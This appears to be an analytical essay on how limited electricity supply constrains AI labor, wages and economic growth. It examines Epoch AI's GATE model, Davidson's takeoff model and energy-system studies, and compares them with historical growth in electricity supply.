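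The current price of about $17 is much closer to the cost floor than to the $240 wage. Agents can't yet replace whole employees, so customers aren't willing to pay an employee's wage for them. Providers may also be charging less than customers would pay and rationing use instead, as Anthropic did when it capped use during peak hours.

### What limited computing power means for wages

The price of AI labor puts a ceiling on human wages for the same work, since no employer would pay a person $200 for something an AI system does equally well for $10. Economists disagree about how low that ceiling will go once AI can do most jobs.

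The economics writer Noah Smith argued in a 2024 essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, that people can keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything. His argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone should do the work they give up the least to do. A good lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from legal work.

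Suppose one unit of computing power can do either $300 worth of programming or $100 worth of customer complaint handling in a day. An employee who can't program can handle $50 worth of complaints. Moving the computing power from programming to complaints would lose the company $200 a day, so it does better to keep the computing power on programming and hire the employee to handle complaints at any wage up to $50 a day, even though AI could handle twice as many.

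This works only while computing power is scarce. If the company gets so much of it that another unit would earn only $40 from programming, it gives up only $40 by using that unit to handle $100 worth of complaints. Half a unit can do the employee's work, so the employee can't earn more than $20. The employee still has a job because of comparative advantage, but the wage has fallen by 60 percent and will keep falling as computing power becomes more plentiful.

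Smith's argument therefore depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as computing power. Electricity and land don't qualify because people need them too. Smith acknowledged that AI could bid such resources away from people and suggested that governments might have to limit how much energy AI uses. Electricity bills in PJM are a mild version of that problem, since they reduce what a given wage can buy even for workers whose jobs AI can't do.

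Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, replied in January 2025 with *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He accepted that trade between people and AI would still benefit both, but pointed out that the principle does not guarantee a wage that covers food and housing. Horses could still pull carts after the truck arrived, yet American farms kept far fewer of them because most were no longer worth the cost of their feed.

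In a standard model of production, more AI workers can lower wages. If output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is all labor, human and AI, the wage is proportional to (K/L)^(1/3). Ten times as much labor with the same capital cuts the wage by 54 percent. Keeping the wage unchanged would take ten times as much capital, or technology that lets the same capital and labor produce 2.2 times as much.

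People who expect wages to hold up reply that an economy with so many AI workers would invest heavily and invent quickly. Both would raise wages, and if capital grew as fast as labor, wages wouldn't fall. Barnett answers that some inputs, such as land and energy, can't grow that fast. A shortage of electricity therefore affects wages in two opposite ways. It protects them by keeping AI workers scarce, but it also limits the growth in machines that would make a larger workforce productive.

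Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, gives the ceiling a more exact form in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. As computing power grows, a person's wage approaches the value of the computing power that would be needed to do that person's work:

wage ceiling = computing power needed to replace the worker × value of that computing power in its best other use

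Labor's share of total income shrinks toward zero because computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. A worker could still earn a good income, though, if the job takes a lot of computing power to replicate or the economy has very profitable uses for computing power.

Energy can stand in for computing power in a rough calculation. If a kWh of inference earns $2.28 in its best use, the ceiling on human pay is $46 a day for work that takes AI 20 kWh, $11 for 5 kWh and 68 cents for 0.3 kWh. Eight hours at the US federal minimum wage pays $58. These ceilings apply only if AI can do the whole job and is plentiful enough to take it over. With 14 to 58 million digital workers and roughly a billion knowledge workers, the supply of AI labor is far from that point, and rising demand would push the value of each kWh well above $2.28 before supply reached it.

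A power cap would slow the fall in wages without stopping it. If power and total spending on AI labor both stay fixed, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of workday-equivalents produced and halves the price of each. That also halves the ceiling on wages for people doing the same work. The ceiling would stay where it was only if total spending on AI labor grew as fast as its efficiency.

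## How economic models of AI automation represent energy

Economic growth partly determines whether total spending on AI labor keeps pace with its efficiency, and growth itself depends partly on AI labor. Economists study feedback loops like this with growth models, which are sets of equations that a computer solves together for many years ahead. If a model has no equation for electricity, it implicitly assumes that enough power will be available.

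GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) is one of the most detailed public models of AI automation. Epoch AI released it in March 2025 with a website where anyone can change the assumptions and rerun it. In the model, AI investment pays for chips, the chips run digital workers, and the digital workers add to world output, part of which funds the next round of investment.

### From investment to output

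In *GATE*, an imaginary planner decides every year how to split world output among consumption, ordinary capital (such as factories), AI chips, research on better chips, and research on better algorithms. The planner tries to maximize people's long-run well-being, giving next year's well-being 5 percent less weight than this year's.

Chip purchases add to Q, the number of calculations that the world's AI chips can do in a year:

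change in Q per year = I × H − 0.3 × Q

I is the amount of money that turns into chips, and H is the number of calculations a year that one dollar of chips provides. The last term removes the 30 percent of chips that fail or become obsolete each year. H starts at 10^18, a figure that Epoch took from the price and speed of Nvidia's H100. Hardware research raises it by 27.5 percent a year at first, but progress slows as H approaches a ceiling of 10^23. Research on algorithms raises S, a multiplier for how much each calculation achieves. S starts at 1, grows by 70 percent a year at first and can't exceed 10,000. Together they give effective compute:

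C = Q × S

The planner then divides effective compute between training and inference. Training determines the extensive margin, the share of economic tasks that AI can do:

share of tasks = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log10(capability) − 30.6) / 5.9

Capability here is the number of calculations in the training run, multiplied by up to 10^2.5 (about 300) for the extra inference that a model can spend on hard tasks. Epoch assumes that computers already do 10 percent of tasks, and that this share stays constant until capability passes 10^30.6, which takes a training run about 230 times as large as the biggest one at the start of 2025. Each further tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do all tasks at 10^36.5. That threshold comes from a 2020 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain and evolution as guides, and it can be set anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 in the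 model.

Inference determines the intensive margin, the number of digital workers on each task:

N = C_task / R

C_task is the inference compute that the planner assigns to the task in a year, and R is the compute needed to match one human worker for a year. R rises a billionfold from the easiest task to the hardest. Epoch based the low end on software that reads printed characters and the high end on an estimate of the human brain's computing power. It multiplied the brain estimate by more than ten because the brain is known to be highly efficient.

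People and digital workers on the same task simply add up. The model then combines all the tasks into a single quantity of labor, L, and combines that with capital K to get output Y:

L = (average over all tasks of (workers on the task)^−0.65)^(−1/0.65)

Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35

A is a constant for the general level of technology. The negative exponent in the first formula means tasks complement each other, so a shortage of labor on some tasks holds back the whole economy. If AI supplies unlimited workers for half of all tasks and people stay in their old jobs, L rises only 2.9-fold, and output doubles with capital unchanged. If the displaced people all move to the other half of tasks, which is GATE's default, output roughly triples.

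Because A is constant in the model, AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms but not on medicine or materials. Epoch says this probably makes the model's growth forecasts too low.

### The electricity behind GATE's workers

R is a number of calculations, so it implies an amount of electricity even though the model never mentions it. An H100 does about 10^15 calculations per second and needs roughly 1,750 watts, counting its share of cooling and other equipment. With 250 working days in a year, GATE's default requirements work out as follows:

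| Task's place in the ranking | Calculations per worker per year | Energy per workday-equivalent | Digital workers per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 10^15 | 0.000002 kWh | 18 trillion |
| Halfway | 3 × 10^19 | 0.06 kWh | 570 million |
| Three quarters of the way | 6 × 10^21 | 11 kWh | 3.2 million |
| Hardest | 10^24 | 1,900 kWh | 18,000 |

These are minimum requirements, which assume a model with all the training the task calls for, running on chips at their full listed speed. Current agents use roughly 2 to 20 kWh per workday-equivalent, which would place their work between two thirds and four fifths of the way up the ranking. They can do far fewer than two thirds of the world's tasks, so either GATE's requirements for ordinary office work are too low or today's models are very far from the minimum, and probably both.

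The table also helps answer a question from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model for Epoch, about whether including inference compute changes the results. For the easier half of tasks it makes almost no difference, because 1 GW would run far more digital workers than anyone could use. For the hardest tasks, 100 GW would support fewer than 2 million digital workers without better algorithms or chips. A power limit would therefore matter more as automation moves toward harder tasks.

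GATE also starts with very little hardware. Its default for the inference compute available at the start of 2025 is 10^28 calculations a year, which about 317,000 H100s could supply using roughly half a gigawatt. Epoch AI had cut its estimate of the world total by a factor of ten because it assumed AI couldn't use all of it. Epoch reports that Broadcom shipped about six times the default's computing power in Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

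### Four places where energy comes in

GATE has no power plants, no grid and no electricity price that changes over time. Energy affects its results only through adjustment costs, a ceiling on hardware efficiency, a heat limit and an optional fixed factor. In the paper's conclusion, Epoch lists electricity supply among the constraints that later versions should include, and says that adding them could change both the timing and the extent of AI deployment.

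**Adjustment costs.** Buying chips quickly costs more than buying them slowly, because suppliers have to expand. If x is the amount of compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the planner pays the normal price times

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / (8x)

Replacing worn-out chips (x = 0.3) costs 2.3 times the normal price. Adding as much compute as already exists (x = 1) costs 10 times the normal price, and adding twice as much costs 39 times. Epoch chose such a steep curve because chip factories are slow to build, citing a study in which 635 factories took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, depending on the region. A shortage of transformers or grid connections could be part of the same cost, but Epoch doesn't mention either in its calibration.

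The formula is a poor substitute for a power limit. The extra cost depends on how fast compute grows, so a planner who builds slowly can avoid nearly all of it, while a cap on power would apply at any pace. The formula also measures computation rather than power. Doubling compute with chips that are twice as efficient adds the same extra cost as doubling the number of data centers, though only the second needs more electricity.

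The default surcharge also looks too high. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, which in GATE would have cost more than ten times the normal price. Nvidia's gross margin is a little over 70 percent, so it sells chips for three to four times what they cost to make, and the model's normal price already includes that margin.

The limit of 10^23 on hardware efficiency (H) assumes that chips eventually become so cheap that electricity is the only cost left. Epoch AI estimates that today's type of transistor could at best perform 5 × 10^15 calculations per joule, and multiplies this by the number of joules a dollar buys. At 1 cent per kWh, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules, which gives around 10^24 calculations per dollar, or 10^23 a year over ten years of use.

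Epoch starts from 10 cents per kWh, so it assumes that the price of electricity falls tenfold. Without that fall, the ceiling would be 10^22. The calculation also uses the efficiency of 4-bit arithmetic, although H starts from the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit limit given in the same passage is 3 × 10^14 operations per joule. Correcting both would lower the ceiling to about 10^21, the lowest value the model accepts.

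Even this would change the results only gradually, because GATE makes the rate of hardware progress proportional to the distance left to the ceiling, measured in factors of ten. Once chips are 100 times better than in 2025, progress runs at 60 percent of its unhindered rate with the default ceiling, 50 percent if electricity stays at 10 cents, and 33 percent with both corrections. In GATE, expensive electricity slows the improvement of chips but never prevents people from running the chips they have.

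**The heat limit.** Computing turns electricity into heat, and enough of it would warm the planet. GATE therefore limits usable compute to 2 × 10^38 calculations a year:

usable compute = 1 / (1/Q + 1/limit)

When Q is small, nearly all of it is usable. When Q equals the limit, half of it is.

**The fixed factor.** GATE's full production formula has another input, F, which stands for things that nobody can make more of, such as land and natural resources:

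Y = A × L^(0.65 − μ) × K^0.35 × F^μ

The weight μ is zero by default, so F has no effect unless a user raises μ. At the highest setting, 0.3, a tenfold increase in labor and capital raises output fivefold instead of tenfold.

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of the Empiricrafting newsletter's podcast, the economist Andrey Fradkin said he couldn't tell whether GATE took energy into account. His co-host Seth Benzell, also an economist, replied, "Energy's in F." If that is right, the default version of GATE ignores energy. Both thought that scarce inputs should hold the economy back more as everything else becomes plentiful, which GATE's type of formula rules out, and Benzell suggested making F a strong complement to the other inputs. That would help, but F affects the whole economy rather than AI specifically. A shortage of F in GATE makes both human and digital workers less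 productive without changing the number of digital workers, whereas a shortage of electricity for data centers would directly reduce that number.

### Testing the heat limit

The heat limit looks most like a power limit, because Epoch calculated it as energy times efficiency. The energy is 5 × 10^22 joules, which is 1 percent of what the Earth gives off to space in a year. The efficiency is again 5 × 10^15 calculations per joule. The product is 2.5 × 10^38 calculations, which Epoch enters as 2 × 10^38.

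That much energy is 100 times what humanity uses in all forms today. As electricity, it would be a constant draw of about 1.6 million GW, more than 400 times the world's average electricity use.

When Epoch built GATE, it relied on estimates that put the world's AI compute at 1 to 3 × 10^29 calculations a year, so GATE's limit was roughly a billion times higher. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents, could do around 6 × 10^29 calculations a year, and the limit was still about 300 million times higher. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, compute would take about 20 years to reach the limit. AI's power use, growing 1.9-fold a year from 30 GW, would match the world's current electricity use in seven to eight years.

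The limit is also far beyond what existing chips could reach. An H100 running at 700 watts does about 1.4 × 10^12 calculations per joule, so enough H100s to reach the limit would need 1.4 × 10^26 joules a year. That is roughly 25 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or more than 60 times counting cooling and the rest of each site. Part of the gap arises because the H100 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the limit is for 4-bit, which takes about a sixteenth of the energy by Epoch's rule. Even after adjusting for that, the chips alone would need more than all the sunlight.

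Users can lower the limit, but only to 8.6 × 10^34 calculations a year, which Epoch got by combining today's world energy consumption with a pessimistic guess about future chips. H100s running on 100 GW do 1.8 × 10^30 calculations a year, so even the lowest setting is nearly 50,000 times too high to represent a 100 GW limit on AI's power.

### Adding a power cap

A power cap needs one new line:

usable compute = the smaller of Q and (energy available to AI in a year × calculations per joule)

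This has the same form as the heat limit, but it uses the energy and chips that exist in a given year instead of a distant physical maximum. At the H100's efficiency, 100 GW could run 57 million H100s, and any more would sit idle. If installed compute started at 30 GW and grew 2.6-fold a year while chips became 40 percent more efficient each year, it would reach this cap around the end of 2027. Usable compute could then grow at most 1.4-fold a year.

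GATE tracks how many calculations chips perform per dollar, but not per joule. Once a site reaches its power cap, halving the price of chips doesn't let it run more calculations, but halving the power each chip draws doubles the number it can run. To represent this, the model would need a variable for the average energy efficiency of installed chips, which would rise only as owners replaced old ones. The planner would also have a reason to scrap working chips early, which GATE's constant 30 percent depreciation rate doesn't allow.

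The modeler would then have to decide whether the planner can buy more power. Power generation would be only about 7 percent of a data center's cost, so a planner who could buy more would always buy enough, and the cap would disappear. To represent the shortages of 2026, the model would need a delay of several years between paying for power and receiving it.

A cap on power would change several of GATE's results. The planner would have no reason to buy far more chips than the available power could run, so investment in hardware would be much lower in the early years. More of the money would go to chips that use less energy and to algorithms, because S multiplies whatever compute the cap allows.

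A fixed power supply would also affect the two margins of automation, the share of tasks AI can do and the number of digital workers, differently. In GATE, training compute accumulates from year to year, while inference compute is used up as it is produced. Suppose AI always had 100 GW of H100s, with no better chips or algorithms, and used half of them for training. By GATE's formula, AI could do 39 percent of tasks after one year and 54 percent after ten, but inference compute would be the same each year. The number of digital workers could still rise on harder tasks, because a larger training run reduces the extra inference they need, but it wouldn't rise on tasks that already use the minimum inference compute.

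The 39 percent is too high because GATE treats all the world's training as a single run. Benzell pointed out that competing companies duplicate each other's work and proposed dividing training compute by five, the number of leading developers. That lowers the figure to about 28 percent.

Better algorithms would affect automation more than the cap does. If S reached its ceiling of 10,000, the half of those 100 GW used for training would be enough for AI to learn every task in a little over a year. With the lowest ceiling in the paper, 50, AI could do about 80 percent of tasks after ten years. In GATE, a power cap therefore delays automation and may not prevent it, but this result depends on the ceiling on S, which Epoch calls highly speculative.

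*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the work of Pascual Restrepo, the Yale economist who tied the ceiling on wages to the computing power needed to replace a worker. This model also leaves out electricity, but it compares an economy in which computing power grows without limit with one in which it approaches a fixed maximum. With unlimited growth, people keep some of the work if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any cost. With a fixed maximum, people can keep some of the work even if AI could do every task, provided some tasks are very expensive to automate. A permanent cap on electricity supply would put the economy in the second situation.

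### What GATE predicts, and the objections

In *GATE*, investment in AI computing may exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level when Epoch released the model. The world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research. While automation is under way, the economy grows 6 to 60 percent a year, or 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent.

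In its documentation, Epoch calls these conditional forecasts, which hold only if the assumptions do, rather than its own forecasts. It recommends the model for studying broad patterns. Epoch considers it unrealistic that, with the default settings, the planner immediately invests 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, in AI. By comparison, the entire industry may invest about $1 trillion in 2027. One reason for the difference is that the planner knows from the start that AI will eventually do every task. An optional setting makes the planner unsure of this, which lowers early investment.

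Benzell and Fradkin objected most strongly to how fast the model's economy grows. They found that the default settings made the world economy grow 23 percent in 2027, and each put the chance of that at about one in a thousand. When Benzell entered the highest training requirement the website allows, growth still reached 10 percent a year by 2030. Both thought a useful planning tool should let users produce a future in which growth doesn't take off. Benzell had given Epoch feedback while it was building the model, and said Epoch hadn't fully addressed his comments.

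Epoch's model lets users limit automation to some extent by setting a maximum share of tasks that AI will ever do, such as 80 percent. According to the documentation, though, this setting usually has little effect on the results until automation reaches the maximum. A power cap would let users slow growth in the early years, when the model's forecasts are hardest to believe.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, was much more positive. Golub praised its treatment of physical limits and thought a good economics journal could publish the paper, but listed several weaknesses. GATE keeps the complementarity between tasks constant, whereas AI that at first helps experienced staff may later supervise or replace them. Golub also found the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and wanted a clearer explanation of why a larger model should need less inference, given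 that larger models usually cost more per token.

Golub mainly disagreed with the idea that AI lets an economy accumulate labor. An instance of a model starts when someone needs it and stops afterward, so the economy accumulates algorithms and hardware instead. Electricity strengthens this objection. An owner can build up a stock of chips over several years, but a power plant must supply the electricity for each hour of a digital worker's time in that same hour.

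Greenblatt thought that GATE's projections were too slow and that its assumptions effectively ignored AI that works faster or better than people. The 95th-percentile scenario on GATE's website was less aggressive than Greenblatt's own median expectation. The model also leaves out the computing power that developers spend on experiments. Greenblatt, who spent about three hours on the review, also asked whether AI could speed up the construction of chip factories. If AI could also speed up the construction of power plants, a power cap would loosen as AI improved.

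### Davidson's takeoff model

GATE borrows several parts from an earlier model by Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson (2023) asked how quickly AI would go from having a noticeable economic effect to matching people at everything. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, his central estimate was about three years from AI that can do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with clearly superhuman AI within another year. Epoch wrote the code for Davidson's model and ran the simulations (Epoch AI, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*).

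GATE takes from Davidson the idea that automation happens over a certain range of training compute, the estimate of the returns to hardware research, and the method for finding the ceiling on calculations per dollar. Energy therefore enters both models in the same way, as part of a distant limit on how good chips can get. GATE mainly adds the economy around this, and Greenblatt thinks it better represents how AI earns money and how that money pays for more chip factories.

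Over GATE's default range, going from 20 to 100 percent of tasks takes about 190,000 times as much effective training compute, so a three-year takeoff would require nearly 60-fold growth a year. Computing capacity now grows 2.6-fold a year, and GATE's software progress adds a factor of 1.7. A leading training run uses about 2.5 percent of the world's AI capacity, and raising that share to 100 percent over the three years would add another factor of 3.4 a year, though this can be done only once. Together these give about 15-fold growth a year, or 8-fold if AI gets no additional power and computing capacity grows only through chip efficiency. Davidson expects AI to close gaps like this by speeding up research. With no growth in power, research would have to contribute about seven times as much progress every year as it does now, though Davidson's own range may differ from GATE's.

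### Starting from the energy system

Energy researchers have instead started with energy supply. The most direct example, *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), models the supply of renewable and non-renewable energy and lets demand grow as long as supply is available. It includes the waste heat that GATE's limit represents. But the researchers choose the growth rates of AI demand and all other demand as inputs, so in the model an energy shortage can't make AI less profitable, and abundant AI can't make the world richer.

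The KAIST study of AI's electricity demand by Kim and colleagues has a more detailed energy system. The researchers added an AI computing industry to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which represents energy supply, land use and emissions and which climate researchers use for long-term scenarios. The new industry buys electricity in the same market as steelworks and households, so the model can work out how the power system responds. The central equation is

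electricity used by AI = calculations performed × electricity per calculation

In the baseline, a 1 percent rise in income increases demand for AI computing by 2.5 percent, and a 1 percent rise in the price of computing lowers demand by 0.7 percent. The baseline also holds electricity use per calculation constant.

In the baseline, US AI data centers use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, around 10 percent of the country's electricity. The 2030 figure is high, since the IEA's projection implies only about 465 TWh for AI-focused data centers worldwide. Growth after 2030 is very low, at about 3.5 percent a year, whereas the electricity use of AI-focused data centers rose by half in 2025.

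Growth is slow because AI demand in the model rises mostly with income, which grows at an ordinary pace. The paper also tests two other paths for efficiency. The rapid one, which lasts until 2035, makes electricity use implausibly low. In the slow one, chips become 2.8 times as efficient every ten years, or about 11 percent a year, compared with the 40 percent that Epoch measures. Under rapid progress, growing demand overtakes the efficiency gains only if income has a very strong effect on AI use, while under slow progress a moderate effect is enough. The date when demand overtakes the gains can shift by decades depending on how long the gains last.

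The absolute amount of computing in the study means little because its baseline uses about 44 times as much electricity per calculation as an H100 with all its supporting equipment. The researchers had doubled the figure they took from the literature so that the total would match observed electricity use. This doesn't invalidate the comparison between scenarios, but the study's calculations per year can't be used in GATE.

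In GATE, AI makes the economy grow and electricity is always available, while GCAM has a market for electricity but no effect of AI on economic growth. Combining them would produce very different numbers from either one. If world output grew 23 percent in a year, as in GATE's default projection for 2027, the KAIST study's baseline link between income and AI use would raise demand for AI computing by 68 percent that year, about 20 times the growth rate the study projects after 2030.

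Even a combined model would miss part of the problem, because Kim and colleagues left local grid limits for later work. In their model, generation can increase when demand rises, but there is no queue for grid connections.

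## What a power limit does to the case for explosive growth

GATE's forecasts of very fast growth rest on an argument that is older than the model and simple enough to check by hand. Economies grow slowly because labor is scarce. AI can do people's work, and companies can add AI workers much faster than a population grows, so output could grow many times faster than it does now.

### The steps of the argument

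The argument that labor holds growth back comes from history. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argued that growth sped up as long as extra output led to more people. That link broke in the late 19th century, when families in richer countries began having fewer children. Automation could restore it, because extra output would pay for more digital workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that growth keeps accelerating if a tenfold increase in everything that investment can buy raises output at least 4.8-fold before any new inventions. A tenfold increase in machines and buildings alone falls well short, raising output only 2.2-fold in the GATE model. Increasing both capital and digital workers tenfold easily passes the threshold.

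Many of the objections are to the claim that AI can do people's work. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* points out that most jobs require physical action, and that the case for explosive growth is vaguer for physical work. But the argument doesn't need full automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the economy in the GATE model can grow more than 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and that growth passes 30 percent a year when AI can do 50 to 70 percent.

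The model's developers tried to slow it down by making investors unsure how far automation would go, letting AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and stopping people from moving to other tasks when AI took over their own. Growth still reached 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation, but none of these changes limits electricity. The developers consider the model's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

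Electricity matters most to the claim that AI labor can multiply quickly. Epoch AI acknowledges that the 7 million digital workers it estimated for OpenAI would be far too few for explosive growth, even if each could do any job, because the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger. Explosive growth would therefore depend on how fast the number of digital workers can rise.

Erdil and Besiroglu test this with a small model that has no technological progress. The economy invests part of its output in digital workers and machines, and it grows more than 30 percent a year if

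cost of a digital worker ≤ (share of output invested)^(10/7) × $150,000

They estimate the cost at about $15,000, based on the computing power of the human brain. At that cost, the condition holds if the economy invests at least 20 percent of its output, which Western countries have done in the past. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices.

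The cost includes a generous allowance for electricity. Erdil and Besiroglu allow $30,000 of energy for an H100 over three years, or about 65 cents per kWh if the chip and its supporting equipment draw 1,750 watts. But electricity enters the model only as a price, so investors who pay it can immediately have as much as they want.

### What the extra workers would need

GATE's formula for labor makes it possible to put quantities on the argument. The model starts with 3.6 billion workers, so half of all tasks employ 1.8 billion people. Suppose AI learns to do that half and everyone stays in their old job. If the total number of workers on those tasks, human and digital, rises to x times its old level, effective labor is multiplied by

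(0.5 × x^(−0.65) + 0.5)^(−1/0.65)

At 20 kWh per workday-equivalent and 250 working days, a digital worker uses 5 MWh a year. The last column of the table is based on a tenth of that.

| Workers on the automated half | Digital workers added | Effective labor | Output, same capital | Electricity at 5 MWh each | Electricity at 0.5 MWh each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.8 billion | 1.36× | 1.22× | 9,000 TWh | 900 TWh |
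| 10 times as many | 16.2 billion | 2.13× | 1.63× | 81,000 TWh | 8,100 TWh |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 2.90× | 2.00× | unlimited | unlimited |

The world generated about 31,700 TWh of electricity in 2025. The first step needs 28 percent of that at the higher energy figure, and the second needs two and a half times the world total. These amounts cover only inference. If inference uses 40 percent of AI's power, AI as a whole needs 2.5 times these amounts.

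The first 9,000 TWh raise effective labor by 36 percent. The next 72,000 TWh raise it by only a further 56 percent, because the half of the economy's work that AI can't do increasingly holds back the rest. Output rises less than effective labor at first and catches up once investment in machines and buildings has grown in proportion.

An economy growing 30 percent a year grows by 36 percent in about 14 months and 2.9-fold in about four years. Automating half of all tasks can therefore produce at most about four years of explosive growth under these assumptions, even with unlimited electricity. Economists call this a level effect, a one-time rise that doesn't change the growth rate afterward.

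The assumption that nobody changes jobs is pessimistic. If people could move freely, 900 million of them would leave the automated tasks, and the same 1.8 billion digital workers, using the same amount of electricity, would raise effective labor by 50 percent instead of 36 percent.

### Why the limit matters more as automation spreads

The next table holds the number of digital workers at 1.8 billion and varies the share of tasks AI can do. People again stay in their jobs.

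| Share of tasks AI can do | Effective labor with 1.8 billion digital workers | Effective labor with unlimited digital workers | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.12× | 1.18× | 66% |
| 30% | 1.26× | 1.73× | 36% |
| 50% | 1.36× | 2.90× | 19% |
| 90% | 1.48× | 34.5× | 1.4% |
| 100% | 1.50× | unlimited | close to zero |

If AI can do a tenth of tasks, 1.8 billion digital workers deliver two thirds of the possible gain, and a lack of electricity for more of them does the economy little harm. The same workforce delivers almost none of the possible gain if AI can do nine tenths of tasks. Better models increase the number of digital workers the economy could use, so a power limit that hardly mattered before becomes the main constraint on output.

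At full automation, digital workers add to the human workforce. If each uses 5 MWh a year, doubling effective labor takes 3.6 billion of them and 18,000 TWh a year. Raising it tenfold takes 32.4 billion and 162,000 TWh, five times what the world generates. From then on, the number of digital workers must grow about as fast as the economy, and so must their electricity use unless each worker needs less power.

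Erdil and Besiroglu's most striking example shows how much the case for explosive growth depends on an unlimited supply of digital workers. With that supply, output rises 100-fold if AI takes over 90 percent of tasks and tasks complement each other somewhat more strongly than in GATE. They warn that output could rise tenfold at most if AI added only nine times the existing labor to each task, and that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run perhaps 100 million simulated workers.

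### How fast electricity supply has grown

With full automation and no efficiency gains, explosive growth would require AI's electricity use to grow about 30 percent a year. No large power system has grown that fast for long.

| Period | Growth a year | Electricity added a year |
|---|---|---|
| World, 1900–2022 | 5.1% | 240 TWh |
| World, 2000–2025 | 3.0% | 660 TWh |
| United States, 1950s and 1960s | 8–10% | 40 TWh |
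| China, 2000–2025 | 8.6% | 370 TWh |
| World solar power, 2015–2025 | 27% | 250 TWh |

The long-run world figures come from Visualizing Energy's *World electricity generation since 1900*, and those since 2000 from Pew Research Center's *Electricity generation has grown much more quickly in Asia than elsewhere*. The American figures come from Ritchie's *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?* Ritchie notes that the high growth rates of the postwar decades added little electricity because the grid was small.

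China is the most relevant precedent because it built a very large power system quickly. Its annual generation rose from 1,356 TWh in 2000 to 10,578 TWh in 2025. That increase of about 9,200 TWh over 25 years is close to the 9,000 TWh a year that the first 1.8 billion digital workers would need at 5 MWh each.

China now builds faster than that average suggests, at least in gigawatts. Its generating capacity rose 16 percent in 2025, or about 540 GW, to 3,890 GW, and the additions included a record 315 GW of solar, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). But CGTN (2026) reports that the country's electricity use rose only 5 percent. A gigawatt of solar panels produces much less over a year than a gigawatt of coal plants, and part of the new supply replaced coal. The growth in capacity still shows that China's factories and builders could increase supply much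 faster than its customers currently need.

Potlogea and Ho report that the best level of AI investment for 2025 in their simulations with the GATE model was $25 trillion. If all of it went to data centers at $30 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for more than 800 GW in a single year, well above China's record for new power plants of all kinds in a year.

For a few years, AI's electricity use can grow much faster than the grid by taking a larger share of new supply. World electricity demand rose by 849 TWh in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), and AI-focused data centers accounted for about 50 TWh of that. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026) forecasts an increase of about 2,100 TWh over 2026 and 2027, or roughly 1,050 TWh a year. If AI's electricity use grew 1.9-fold a year from 155 TWh in 2025, it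 would increase by 140 TWh in 2026 and by about 960 TWh in 2029, which would be nearly all of the world's annual increase if total demand kept growing at the IEA's forecast rate. In 2030 it would increase by another 1,800 TWh. AI's power use can't keep growing at its present pace beyond about 2029 unless the world's electricity supply starts growing much faster than it ever has.

Solar power is the best reason to think electricity supply might grow fast enough for explosive growth. Ember reports that solar generation rose 30 percent in 2025, to 2,778 TWh, and has been doubling roughly every three years. If that continued and AI got all the additional solar electricity, AI would have an extra 9,000 TWh a year after a little over six years and an extra 81,000 after about 15. At 0.5 MWh per digital worker, powering the same numbers of digital workers would take just over one year and about six.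 Both estimates are optimistic, since other customers want that electricity too, and the batteries installed in 2025 could move only 14 percent of the new solar output to other hours of the day.

### Doing more work with the same electricity

The strongest objection to the power-limit argument is that AI may not need much more electricity. At full automation, the number of digital workers can grow as fast as energy efficiency improves, even if the power supply is fixed. The energy efficiency of chips has been improving by about 40 percent a year, faster than the 30 percent annual growth that defines explosive growth. If current transistor technology can still become 70 times as efficient, those gains could sustain 30 percent growth for about 16 years without any more power. Better software would add to these gains.

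If owners replaced 30 percent of their chips each year, the depreciation rate in GATE, the average chip would be about 60 percent as efficient as the newest one. Average efficiency would still improve by 40 percent a year once the mix of chip ages stabilized, so slow replacement would reduce the number of digital workers but slow the growth in that number only temporarily.

If AI took on harder work that needed 40 percent more computing each year to do the equivalent of a workday, however, better chips would only keep the AI workforce from shrinking.

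### Paying more for electricity

AI labor could be worth its electricity at almost any price. World output of $110 trillion a year comes to about $30,600 per worker, and GATE attributes 65 percent of it, or roughly $20,000, to labor. A digital worker that replaced an average person and used 5 MWh a year would produce about $4 of value per kWh, compared with an electricity price of 6 to 15 cents. At 0.5 MWh a year, the value would be $40 per kWh.

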